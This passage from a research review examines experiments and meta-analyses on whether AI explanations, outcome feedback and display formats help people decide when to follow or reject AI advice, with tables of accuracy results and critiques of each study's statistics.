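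Overall, people were right on 59% of claims unaided, 73% with passages from Wikipedia, and 74% with the model's explanation. Reading the explanation took much less time, at 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 for the passages. But results differed sharply depending on whether the model was right:

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
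|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People were eight points more accurate with explanations than with passages when the model was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. By the formula in the previous section, they would do equally well with either if the model were right about 70% of the time (19 / 27). If the model were more accurate than that and people kept responding to explanations in the same way, they would do better overall with explanations, but still much worse on the claims the model got wrong.

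People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. In one case, the model called a claim false and then gave facts that supported the claim. Explanations without a contradiction gave people little to check, and some participants wrote that they trusted the model because they knew nothing about the topic.

Si and colleagues had no advice-only condition, so the 35% accuracy doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations. People might have followed the model's wrong answers nearly as often without explanations, as Kim and colleagues' participants did.

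The group that saw both passages and explanations had material to check the answer, but was right on only 43% of the claims the model got wrong. Evidence helps only if people use it well, and the passages didn't always contain everything they needed. Si and colleagues conclude that showing both had no added benefit. However, weighting the two columns by the model's 78% accuracy gives this group an overall accuracy of about 77%, the highest of the five. With 16 people per group, the study was too small to detect an advantage of a few points.

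*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of written explanations by making the same evidence available to everyone. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty and two evidence documents that participants could click to open. One group also got reasons for the verdict, another got reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, and the third got no explanation. For each claim, participants chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. The AI was right on half of the claims.

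| | Reasons for certainty | Reasons for verdict | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Average trust score (10 to 50) | 33.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The explanations made no significant difference to reliance or trust, although a difference of a few points could easily go undetected with groups of about 70 people. People rated the explanations as more helpful than no explanation. The clearest effect was that people given written reasons were much less likely to open all the documents. They seem to have used the reasons partly as a substitute for the documents.

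People who trusted the AI more were also less likely to say they had used the evidence (r = −0.29). Trust may have made them less careful, or reading the evidence may have lowered their trust. Warren and colleagues also report that people with more trust followed the AI more often (r = 0.43), but this result is doubtful because they give negative correlations within all three groups, and the groups' averages are too similar for the overall correlation to be positive.

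Participants in Warren and colleagues' study opened evidence far more often than Kim and colleagues' participants opened links to outside websites. The cost-benefit account would predict this, because Warren and colleagues showed the documents on the same screen. But the studies also differed in other ways. Warren and colleagues had no group without evidence, so they can't show that access to it reduced overreliance.

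Their rate of overreliance also isn't directly comparable with Si and colleagues' results. Their participants could choose to do more research if they doubted the AI, without having to find the right answer. Si and colleagues' participants had to judge each claim true or false, even when unsure.

### When no explanation can settle the answer

Some answers can't be checked when the decision is made, however good the explanation is. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical details. An AI predicts that both will repay, but one of them defaults. If a loan officer follows the AI's advice for both, that counts as appropriate reliance for the applicant who repays and overreliance for the one who defaults, although the officer had no way to tell them apart.

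This limits how much explanations can help people predict risk. Suppose even an ideal reader of the application could predict repayment correctly only 85% of the time, and the AI is right 83% of the time. A loan officer who sees the same facts can then beat the AI by at most two percentage points, whatever explanation she gets. She could do better only with information the AI lacks, such as something she learned from talking to the applicant. An explanation might still help her notice that the AI used a wrong income figure, but it can't confirm that the applicant will repay.

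Researchers can estimate part of this limit before testing an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* compares an ideal decision-maker who sees the facts of each case with one who knows only how common each outcome is. If seeing the facts adds little, no explanation calculated from them can add much either.

Fok and Weld propose judging reliance by the user's strategy instead of the outcome. They consider it appropriate to follow advice if the AI was more likely than the user to be right, given what the user knew at the time. A loan officer who follows a much more accurate AI's advice to approve a loan has made a sensible decision, even if the applicant defaults. To apply this standard, researchers must estimate how likely both the person and the AI were to be right, which is harder than comparing a decision with a recorded outcome.

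A user who always defers to whichever is more accurate on average, herself or the AI, can't outperform the better of the two. To outperform both, she has to know which kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but often misjudges snowy scenes. Experienced photographers override it in the snow without needing an explanation for each picture.

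## How feedback and learning change the effect

People who take advice from an AI could learn where it tends to make mistakes, but only if they find out which of its answers were wrong. Most experiments on explanations don't give participants this feedback.

### How a user could learn when to reject advice

Suppose an AI's loan recommendations are right 80% of the time. In 20 of every 100 applications, the longest bar in the chart is for a missing credit history, and the AI is right on only eight of those. It is right on 72 of the other 80. If a loan officer who has been following every recommendation starts deciding for herself whenever that bar is the longest, and gets 70% of those cases right, her accuracy rises from 80% to 86% (72 + 14 correct decisions).

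To discover this rule, she has to see the recommendation and its chart, make a decision, find out the right answer, and notice over many cases that the AI's mistakes tend to come with that bar. If nobody tells her the right answers, she can learn from the charts what the AI pays attention to, but not when it is wrong. She may then judge the AI by how often it agrees with her, which is a poor guide if they make the same mistakes. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, cite an earlier experiment by Lu and Yin in which people with little feedback judged the AI this way.

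Even with outcome feedback, she would need time to notice the pattern. In 30 decisions she would see about six applications with that bar. The AI would be wrong on three or four of them on average, but there is an 18% chance that it would be wrong on two or fewer, and she would then have little reason to be suspicious.

She could also learn the rule without a chart, since the application itself shows that the credit history is missing. The chart might help her learn it faster by narrowing eleven facts to the one or two worth watching. It can't help if the AI's mistakes are unrelated to what the chart shows.

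Outside the laboratory, it is hard to learn from feedback on lending decisions, because repayment takes years and a bank never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

### What the 74 papers gave people to learn from

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and records how much opportunity participants had to learn. (An earlier version was titled *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*.) The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 decisions, and did not tell participants the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback in any condition, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from one decision to the next.

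Berger and colleagues then split the effect sizes by whether people got feedback and whether they got explanations. The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals. Each has a 95% chance of containing the true value if the statistical model is right.

| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |

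These figures measure synergy, meaning how well the person and the AI perform together relative to the better of the two alone. They don't compare advice with and without explanations, so the 0.30 doesn't mean that explanations raised accuracy by 0.30 standard deviations.

In comparisons with explanations, the gap between feedback and no feedback is 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94). The data favour models in which feedback matters over models in which it doesn't by about 21 to 1. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations improve synergy mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

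The evidence for this is weaker than those odds suggest. The 0.30 comes from only 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback, and its interval includes zero. (The total of 172 is higher than the 142 comparisons with explanations in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis, so the two teams may have coded some studies differently.) None of the 74 papers randomly assigned feedback. The case for a special benefit from combining feedback with explanations also depends on analyzing comparisons with and without explanations separately, and the estimates without explanations are so imprecise that feedback might help there too.

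Confounding is a particular worry because only four of the ten papers with feedback also tested explanations. One of the four is Bansal and colleagues' experiment, which found synergy with and without explanations and used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Some of the positive average may therefore come from that choice of tasks. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each of Vaccaro and colleagues' moderators added in turn, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 models, but with only four papers such adjustments can do little to rule out confounding.

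Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment is another of the four. Like Bansal and colleagues' experiment, it had a group that got the same feedback and AI advice but no explanations. This makes it possible to separate the effect of explanations from the effect of feedback, which Berger and colleagues' averages don't allow. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in either experiment, even with feedback.

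The averages might also understate learning, because most papers report one score for the whole session, which mixes early decisions, made before anyone could have learned much, with later ones. Berger and colleagues found decision-by-decision data for three studies. In these, people moved towards an AI that was better than they were only when they had informative signals to learn from.

### Whether to keep studying explanations

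Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give explanations less attention. Berger and colleagues reply that the average result behind this suggestion comes mostly from experiments that gave people little chance to learn. They cite Hullman, Kale and Hartline, who argue that some experiments on AI advice don't give even a perfectly rational participant enough information to identify the right answer. On this view, researchers have been blaming people or explanations for a result that the design of the experiments made likely.

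The reply weakens the strongest reading of Vaccaro and colleagues' result. Their average comes mostly from short sessions without feedback, so it doesn't measure how explanations affect someone who has used a system for a year and seen where it fails. But a defender of the result could answer that many real decisions also come without prompt feedback. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether her decisions were right, and an experiment without feedback may be more realistic for her work.

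Both sides also compare results across different studies, so neither can separate the effect of explanations or feedback from other differences between the studies. Another single-session experiment without feedback would probably add little to what Haag's meta-analysis already shows. An experiment that randomly varies both explanations and feedback would add much more, and Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary people's opportunities to learn.

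### An experiment that varied both

Ahn and colleagues had already run two experiments of this kind, with 800 and 711 people. Participants read about couples who had met through speed dating and estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. They judged 12 couples without help, the first two for practice, then went through the same couples again with an AI's estimates and could revise their answers. The AI's accuracy in testing was about 79%.

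In the second round, a third of the participants saw only the AI's estimate. Another third also saw a chart of which facts most affected the AI's estimates overall, and the rest saw a chart of which facts affected its estimate for that couple. Half of each group found out after every answer whether the couple had gone on a second date.

Ahn and colleagues measured reliance as the weight people gave to the AI's advice, which is how far they moved from their first answer divided by the distance between that answer and the AI's. Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's 80% and moves to 60% has a weight of 0.5. The researchers measured performance as error, the distance between the final answer and the actual outcome, so a negative effect is an improvement. The table gives effects in standard deviations and uses the midpoint of each reported interval as the estimate.

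| | Weight on advice, first experiment | Weight on advice, second experiment | Error, first experiment | Error, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) | −0.16 (−0.27 to −0.06) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.06) |
| Overall chart | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.04) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Chart for the couple | 0.13 (−0.004 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |

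In Ahn and colleagues' experiments, feedback made people rely more on the AI, and in the first experiment it also made their answers more accurate. Neither chart had a detectable effect on accuracy, and there was no sign that the charts worked better with feedback than without it. For the overall chart in the first experiment, the interval rules out an extra reduction in error with feedback of more than about 0.125 standard deviations.

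That limit isn't directly comparable with Hedges' g. Ahn and colleagues standardised single answers, which vary more than a person's average over ten, so 0.125 on their scale could be a g of up to about 0.4. Berger and colleagues' averages imply that feedback produced a gain of 0.60 with explanations and 0.12 without, a larger extra benefit of about 0.48. An interaction that large therefore looks unlikely for that chart in this task, but a smaller one is possible.

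However, the experiments gave people little to learn from. If the AI was as accurate on these 12 couples as in testing, participants saw it make two or three mistakes, too few for anyone to work out which bars tend to go with a wrong answer. Ahn and colleagues have good evidence that brief feedback doesn't make explanations useful, but they didn't test feedback over hundreds of cases.

Their exploratory analyses suggest that people sometimes learned the wrong lesson from feedback. After people saw that following the AI had made an answer worse, they gave its advice less weight on the next couple and made larger errors. They treated a single bad outcome as strong evidence about the AI, though it is weak evidence about an adviser that is wrong a fifth of the time.

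People with feedback also gave more extreme answers. They went beyond the AI's estimate in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without feedback, and moved away from it in 7%, compared with 3%. Ahn and colleagues think this explains why so much extra reliance brought so little extra accuracy. If their curve is right, I would put less weight on people going beyond the estimate than on people moving away from it, because error kept falling until people moved about twice as far as needed to reach the AI's estimate.

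Their measure of error also rewards extreme answers. Someone who thinks a second date is 70% likely has a lower expected error if she answers 100% (0.30) than if she answers 70% (0.42).

### Telling people where the AI fails

Developers who already know an AI's weaknesses can tell users about them, so users don't have to discover them. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people supervised a changing system with an AI's support. Some participants received information about one specific weakness of the AI, and others used the same AI without that information. The informed group performed better, particularly when the AI made mistakes. Knowing about the weakness didn't lower their trust in the AI after they had used it.

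Unlike a chart of the reasons for one answer, this information gives people the rule that the loan officer would otherwise have to work out from dozens of outcomes. Rieger and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that knowing where an AI fails improves performance, but not that people can learn this from ordinary explanations. The approach also requires the developer to have already found the weakness.

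Developers can try to find an AI's weak spots automatically. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to sort cases by how often the first model got them right. They then asked 272 people to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000. Each participant made 10 practice predictions and 40 scored ones, and learned the right answer after each. The AI was right 80% of the time.

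| Help from the AI | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Recommendation only | 79.0% |
| Recommendation, with a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Recommendation, with the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Recommendation, with the AI's confidence | 82.5% |

People who saw only recommendations scored no better than the AI, even after 50 rounds of feedback. Feedback alone doesn't seem to have taught them which recommendations to reject. Those who also saw the AI's accuracy for similar people scored 2.5 points higher, or one more correct prediction in 40. For these scores, Behzad and colleagues report statistical significance only for comparisons with the unaided group, which they recruited separately, so the gain over recommendations alone is uncertain.

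People's responses to the AI's mistakes are more informative. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that the extra figure was low for four of the AI's eight mistakes and misleadingly high for the other four. People who saw either figure followed fewer of the mistakes with a low figure, and more of those with a high one, than people who saw only recommendations. They were using the figures, but the figures could help only with the four mistakes where they were low. Feedback after every prediction didn't stop people from trusting a figure that was misleadingly high.

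### What people learn about the task itself

Explanations might also teach people to do the task better without the AI. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) describes an experiment with 221 people. After each decision, one group saw only the right answer, and a second group also saw an explanation of it. The second group learned more, with an average learning score of 0.320 compared with 0.138, and a repeat of the experiment with 270 people gave the same result. A third group saw an explanation before deciding, but got no recommended answer and no feedback. They learned about as much as the second group (0.342), so people can learn a task from explanations without feedback if they have to reach the answer themselves.

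If people can learn from explanations, they might also learn errors from incorrect ones. In *Don’t Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants classified six pictures alone, then 12 with or without help, then six more alone. The language model GPT-4o supplied the advice, and the researchers made sure it was always right. One group also got correct explanations, and another got explanations that described features of the wrong style.

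| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy during the 12 pictures | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues' main test doesn't support the claim in their abstract that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task, a claim that *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) repeats. People who had read incorrect explanations did about as well afterwards as those who had seen only advice, and the nine-point gap between incorrect and correct explanations could be chance (p = 0.085). The group that read incorrect explanations also improved by 11 points from their first attempt, while the unaided group got slightly worse.

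Spitzer and colleagues also point to the large drop in accuracy when the AI's help ended. But the drop was almost the same for people who had received no explanations, and anyone who loses an adviser that is always right will do worse, whatever they have learned.

Correct explanations look promising, because people who saw them scored seven percentage points higher on the final test than people who got only advice. Judging from the researchers' other comparisons, that difference has a standard error of about five points, so it too could be due to chance. Each person classified only six pictures in that test, so one picture changed a score by 17 points.

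The harm showed most clearly in how people described the three styles. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters. People who had read incorrect explanations scored lower than those who had seen only advice (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests), even though the two groups identified buildings about equally well. Those who read the explanations had learned to name the styles from the AI's correct answers, but had also picked up some of its wrong reasons.

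## How the form of the explanation matters

In Haag's meta-analysis, feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals didn't differ significantly in their effect on accuracy, so the type of explanation doesn't account for the mixed results by itself. Most comparisons of formats change the content of the explanation as well as its form. For example, a bar chart and a set of past cases look different, but they also give the user different information. To find out whether form matters, a researcher has to present the same information in different forms. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this with mazes, and people followed wrong advice less often when the AI drew its route as a line than when it listed the same route in words.

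### Matching the display to the task

The usual account of why form might matter is cognitive fit theory, which the information-systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed in 1991 to explain when graphs work better than tables. People solve a problem using a mental picture they build from the task and the display. They can use the display directly if it suits the steps the task requires. Otherwise they first have to translate it, which takes effort and causes mistakes.

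Suppose an AI gives the average loan applicant an approval score of 70 and gives one applicant 30. His missing credit history takes off 28 points, the size of the loan 15 and his income 7, while his steady job adds 10. A designer can show these four numbers as a bar chart or as a table. The content is the same, but which display works better depends on what the loan officer has to do:

| The officer's task | With a bar chart | With a table of numbers |
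|---|---|---|
| Find what counted most against him | Look for the longest bar | Read and compare every number |
| Work out how much the loan size and his income took off together | Judge two lengths, convert them to points and add | Add 15 and 7 |
| Decide whether he will repay | Weigh up the application herself | Weigh up the application herself |

Neither display suits the last task, which is the one that experiments on decision accuracy usually set.

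Haag uses the theory to explain his result. If each type of explanation suits some tasks and not others, its gains and losses could cancel out across studies. He cites one experiment in which feature attributions helped people classify medical images and another in which they did little for people making quick classifications. Both results are consistent with the theory, as he says, but the opposite results would have been too, because nobody measured how well each display suited each task. To test the theory, researchers would have to list the steps a task requires and predict which display supports them best before collecting data.

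### Similar cases or a chart of reasons

One small study suggests that examples can work much better than feature attributions. For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues recruited 26 people, most of them experienced with machine learning. Half judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half read someone's online biography and picked their profession from five options.

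Participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same 16 with an AI's advice, thinking aloud as they went. For eight cases they saw a feature attribution, which was a bar chart for incomes and coloured words for biographies. For the other eight they saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each. The AI was right on 10 of the 16 cases. The counts that Chen and colleagues report give these accuracies:

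| Task | Support | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 73% | 41% | 61.1% |
| Income | Feature attribution | 86% | 18% | 60.6% |
| Income | Examples | 91% | 38% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | None | 68% | 47% | 60.0% |
| Biographies | Feature attribution | 89% | 23% | 64.4% |
| Biographies | Examples | 85% | 49% | 71.2% |

When the AI was right, people did better with either feature attributions or examples. When it was wrong, they did much worse with feature attributions but about as well as before with examples.

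These figures are imprecise because only 13 people did each task. The gap between examples and feature attributions is 10.5 points on the income task and 6.8 on the biography task, each with a margin of error of roughly 10 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues tested each format against unaided decisions, not against the other format, and they call their statistics exploratory. The study also had no advice-only condition, so it can't show whether either format beats plain advice.

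The researchers conclude that examples produced complementary performance, because people shown examples scored 71% on each task while the AI scored 62.5%. But the AI scored that low because the researchers had included extra wrong advice. On ordinary cases, it was right 80.8% of the time for incomes and 75.4% for biographies. If the AI were right that often and people responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the study, they would score about 81% and 76% with examples, about the same as the AI alone.

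The two formats also carried different information. The bar charts and coloured words described how the AI reached its answer, while the examples showed whether it had been right about similar people. Knowing whether the AI had been right seems to explain almost all of the examples' advantage. People saw examples beside wrong advice 78 times. In 23 of those cases, the AI had also been wrong about both examples, and people made the right decision in 20 of them. In the other 55 cases, people were right only 14 times, or 25%, close to the 21% with feature attributions. Whenever the AI had been wrong about both examples, its advice on the new case was also wrong.

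So the examples may have helped mainly by showing where the AI fails, much like the accuracy figures for similar people that Behzad and colleagues tested. A sentence such as "the AI was wrong about the two most similar people" might have worked just as well, though nobody tested this. An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin is consistent with this explanation. They used only examples the AI had got right, so the examples couldn't show where it fails, and they found no advantage for examples over feature attributions.

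The participants' comments suggest that the explanation's form may have had some effect too. Chen and colleagues describe three ways people came to reject the AI's advice. Some already had a strong view of the right answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn good money and ignored the AI. Others disagreed with the AI's reasons, and others noticed a sign that it was unreliable.

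Feature attributions seemed to interfere with the first route. The coloured words were in the biography itself, and one participant described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading more of the text. The examples were separate from the case, so people could form their own view first. In eight of the income decisions with a bar chart, people switched from their own correct answer to the AI's wrong one. In five of those, they said they had no strong view and deferred to the AI. These comments are people's own descriptions of their thinking, and they don't establish whether a different layout would have changed their decisions.

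### One layout with two kinds of content

Cau and Spano's loan trial tested more formats on more people, with about 48 in each of its six groups. They predicted that feature attributions would give the highest accuracy, but found no support for this. They report in their abstract that counterfactuals improved accuracy. However, that result (p = 0.0149) missed the 0.01 threshold they had set to account for multiple tests, and they found no significant differences between any two groups.

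The two formats also had nearly the same estimated effect on the log-odds of a right decision, 0.39 for counterfactuals and 0.34 for feature attributions. If people in the comparison group got 50% of loans right, these effects would raise accuracy to about 60% and 58%. The trial therefore gives little reason to prefer either format.

The study used almost identical screens to show counterfactuals, which were invented applications, and examples, which were real ones. If the counterfactuals did help more than the examples, the layout couldn't be the reason.

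In a later, unplanned analysis, Cau and Spano split the results by whether the AI was right. They take the figures to mean that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow correct advice, but I think the figures suggest that people rejected more bad advice and followed about the same amount of good advice. The effect on accuracy was 0.87 in log-odds when the AI was wrong and only 0.03 (0.87 − 0.84) when it was right. This benefit would be valuable if it held up, and it is plausible, since three small changes that each reverse the answer might show a user how fragile the advice is. But the result is one of many from that analysis, so it needs to be tested in a new trial.

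The examples in this trial made no measurable difference. Cau and Spano modelled them on those of Chen and colleagues but left out the true outcomes, so people couldn't see where the AI had been wrong. That may be why the two studies had different results for examples, although they also differed in their tasks, participants and design.

### Showing people how the model works

A developer can show users the formula behind all of a model's answers instead of explaining just one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, which multiplied numbers describing each apartment by fixed amounts and added the results.

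Some people saw the model's formula along with its predicted price. The formula showed amounts such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the price without the formula. In each group, some people had a model that used two facts about each apartment, and the rest had one that used eight. Everyone saw the same eight facts about the same apartments, and the predicted prices were the same except for one unusual apartment. Because the formula gave people extra information, the study tested added content as well as presentation.

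In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions most accurately. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model without seeing its formula (p = 0.5). People with a model made better estimates than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model's price.

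The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms, which made its predicted price far too high. People who could see the formula could have spotted this, but their estimates were closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see it (p = 0.003). The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average (p < 0.001).

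This didn't happen in the third experiment (p = 0.847), in which 999 people priced every apartment before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overloaded people with numbers, so that they overlooked the unusual apartment. People who had already priced it themselves would have been more likely to notice it. In the first two experiments, people had also guessed the model's price before giving their own. Those who knew the formula may have accurately guessed a price that was too high and then stuck to it. The third experiment left out this guess.

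The researchers ran a fourth experiment with 800 people to distinguish between these explanations. Participants did not guess the model's price, and half of them saw a red warning beside two apartments with an unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people again stayed closer to the inflated prices if they saw the formula (p < 0.001 for both apartments). With the warning, the formula made no significant difference (p = 0.996 and p = 0.101).

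Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the warning removed the harm, but they don't report a direct test of the difference between the two groups. If standard errors were similar in both groups, their test statistics imply that the warning reduced the formula's effect for one apartment (p ≈ 0.01), but the reduction for the other could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19). The evidence that a visible formula can make people less likely to notice a large error is stronger than the evidence about why, because the effect appeared in three of the four experiments.

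These results fit cognitive fit theory well. A short formula gives the exact steps needed to work out what the model will predict, and people who saw it did that best. But the formula doesn't draw attention to apartments for which its predictions are poor. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues didn't derive their hypotheses from the theory, however, and before the first experiment they predicted only that groups would differ in how well they corrected errors, not which would do worse.

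More detail also seemed to make people less accurate on ordinary apartments. In the first two experiments, people who saw all the amounts in the eight-fact formula made larger errors than the other groups that were shown a model (p = 0.007 and p < 0.001), although the researchers ran this comparison only after seeing the results. They suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, and warning users about unusual cases.

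### Explanations written to persuade

Language models make it easier to present the same recommendation in a flat or a persuasive style. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Each person made 20 scored decisions and learned the right answer after each one.

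A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations were similar in length and reading level, and the researchers used only cases for which GPT-4o gave the same prediction in all three styles. But GPT-4o wrote each explanation separately, so the arguments could differ as well as the tone, and the extremely persuasive versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language. The comparison therefore varies mostly, but not only, the form of the explanation.

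Neither the explanations nor their style made a significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and the extreme version seemed to add less, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. Marusich and colleagues had predicted that more persuasive text would increase reliance and reduce accuracy, but neither happened.

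In every condition, people followed right advice more often than wrong advice. But people who saw explanations followed both kinds of advice more often than people who saw only the prediction, and the increase for wrong advice was as large as the increase for right advice, or in some cases larger. If an AI is right 70% of the time, equal increases of five percentage points would still raise accuracy by two points, which an experiment with 80 people per condition could easily miss.

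Marusich and colleagues also counted how many people scored higher than the AI on the cases they saw:

| Shown with the prediction | People who beat the AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 of 80 | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | 25 of 80 | 31.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 of 80 | 22.5% |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 of 80 | 23.8% |

The two persuasive styles together were 7.5 points below the other two conditions, with an interval from about 2 points above to 17 points below, so the difference could be due to chance. Persuasive text might make wrong advice harder to reject, but this experiment is only weak evidence that it does. People also took much longer to decide with the extreme version, even though timing started only after the whole text had appeared.

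### Asking questions or reading a dashboard

People can also ask a language model questions about data they would otherwise read from charts. This could suit some tasks better than others.

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) used cognitive fit theory to design a test of how form matters before they collected any data. They asked 134 people who make decisions in industry to complete three manufacturing tasks of increasing complexity. The harder tasks required people to find and combine more pieces of information. Each person used either a dashboard of charts and tables or a conversational agent built on a language model.

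A conversation gives one answer at a time, which suits tasks that need only one or two facts. Tasks that involve comparing many figures suit a dashboard, which keeps them in view together. If this explanation is right, the conversational agent's advantage should shrink as tasks become more complex.

People using the agent reported less mental workload overall and finished the less demanding tasks faster, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither interface was consistently better for accuracy. If each task had one right answer, comparing about 67 people per interface would give a margin of error of up to 17 percentage points on any one task, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference in accuracy.

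This supports the theory better than an explanation devised after the results would, but the theory is still hard to refute. Figliè and colleagues expect a poor fit to increase workload, which then slows decisions, reduces accuracy, or both, so slower decisions would support the theory even if accuracy didn't change.

The study is also only indirect evidence about explanations of AI advice. The dashboard involved no AI, and the two groups didn't necessarily see the same information, because the agent selected and summarised data that the dashboard left on display. The researchers measured reliance by asking people how willing they would be to rely on the system for later decisions, not by observing what they did. Participants did not prefer the agent as the only basis for those decisions. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining the agent with the dashboard, so that people can ask a question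 in ordinary language and then check the answer against charts that stay on the screen.

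## Why trust and satisfaction can rise without better decisions

In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people rated written reasons as more helpful than no reasons, but the reasons had no detectable effect on when they relied on the AI. This can happen because a user may rate a system highly when its text is fluent, its advice matches her own view, or she did well on the task, but to make better decisions she has to know which advice to reject.

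### The pooled link between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between how explainable an AI system is and how much its users trust it. People tend to trust more explainable systems more, but explainability is associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

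The studies' results also vary much more than chance would explain (I² = 78%). The variance Atf and Lewis report for the true correlations implies that about 95% of them lie between roughly 0 and 0.4. Explainability may therefore have almost no link with trust in some settings and a fairly strong one in others.

Atf and Lewis give the correlation as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, with slightly different intervals. They also give two values for how many standard errors it lies from zero, 17.1 and 7.7, and only the larger fits the intervals. They call the correlation "moderate" in the abstract, "weak" in the results and "low" in the conclusion; it is weak by the cut-offs they cite. These inconsistencies don't change the finding that the average correlation is positive and small.

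The correlation of 0.196 does not establish that explanations do much more for trust than for decisions. If all 90 studies had randomly given half of their participants an explanation, it would correspond to a g of about 0.40, more than four times Haag's average effect on accuracy. But Atf and Lewis did not require random assignment, and the studies cover topics as different as data governance and interface design. Sixty of them measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used methods such as interviews and observation.

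Suppose a survey asks people to rate the clarity and trustworthiness of an AI system they already use. Someone may trust the system because it is clear, or find it clear because they already trust it. They may also rate it highly on both because it is usually right, or because they rate everything highly. Any of these would produce a positive correlation between the two ratings, even if adding an explanation changed nobody's trust. Randomly choosing who sees the explanation rules out these possibilities.

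Trust can also come from something other than the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents tried a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations did little to increase their trust, which came mostly from knowing that researchers, not a company, had built the tool.

### Reasons with no content

In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library copying machine to let someone else go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the person said they were in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to anyone using the machine.

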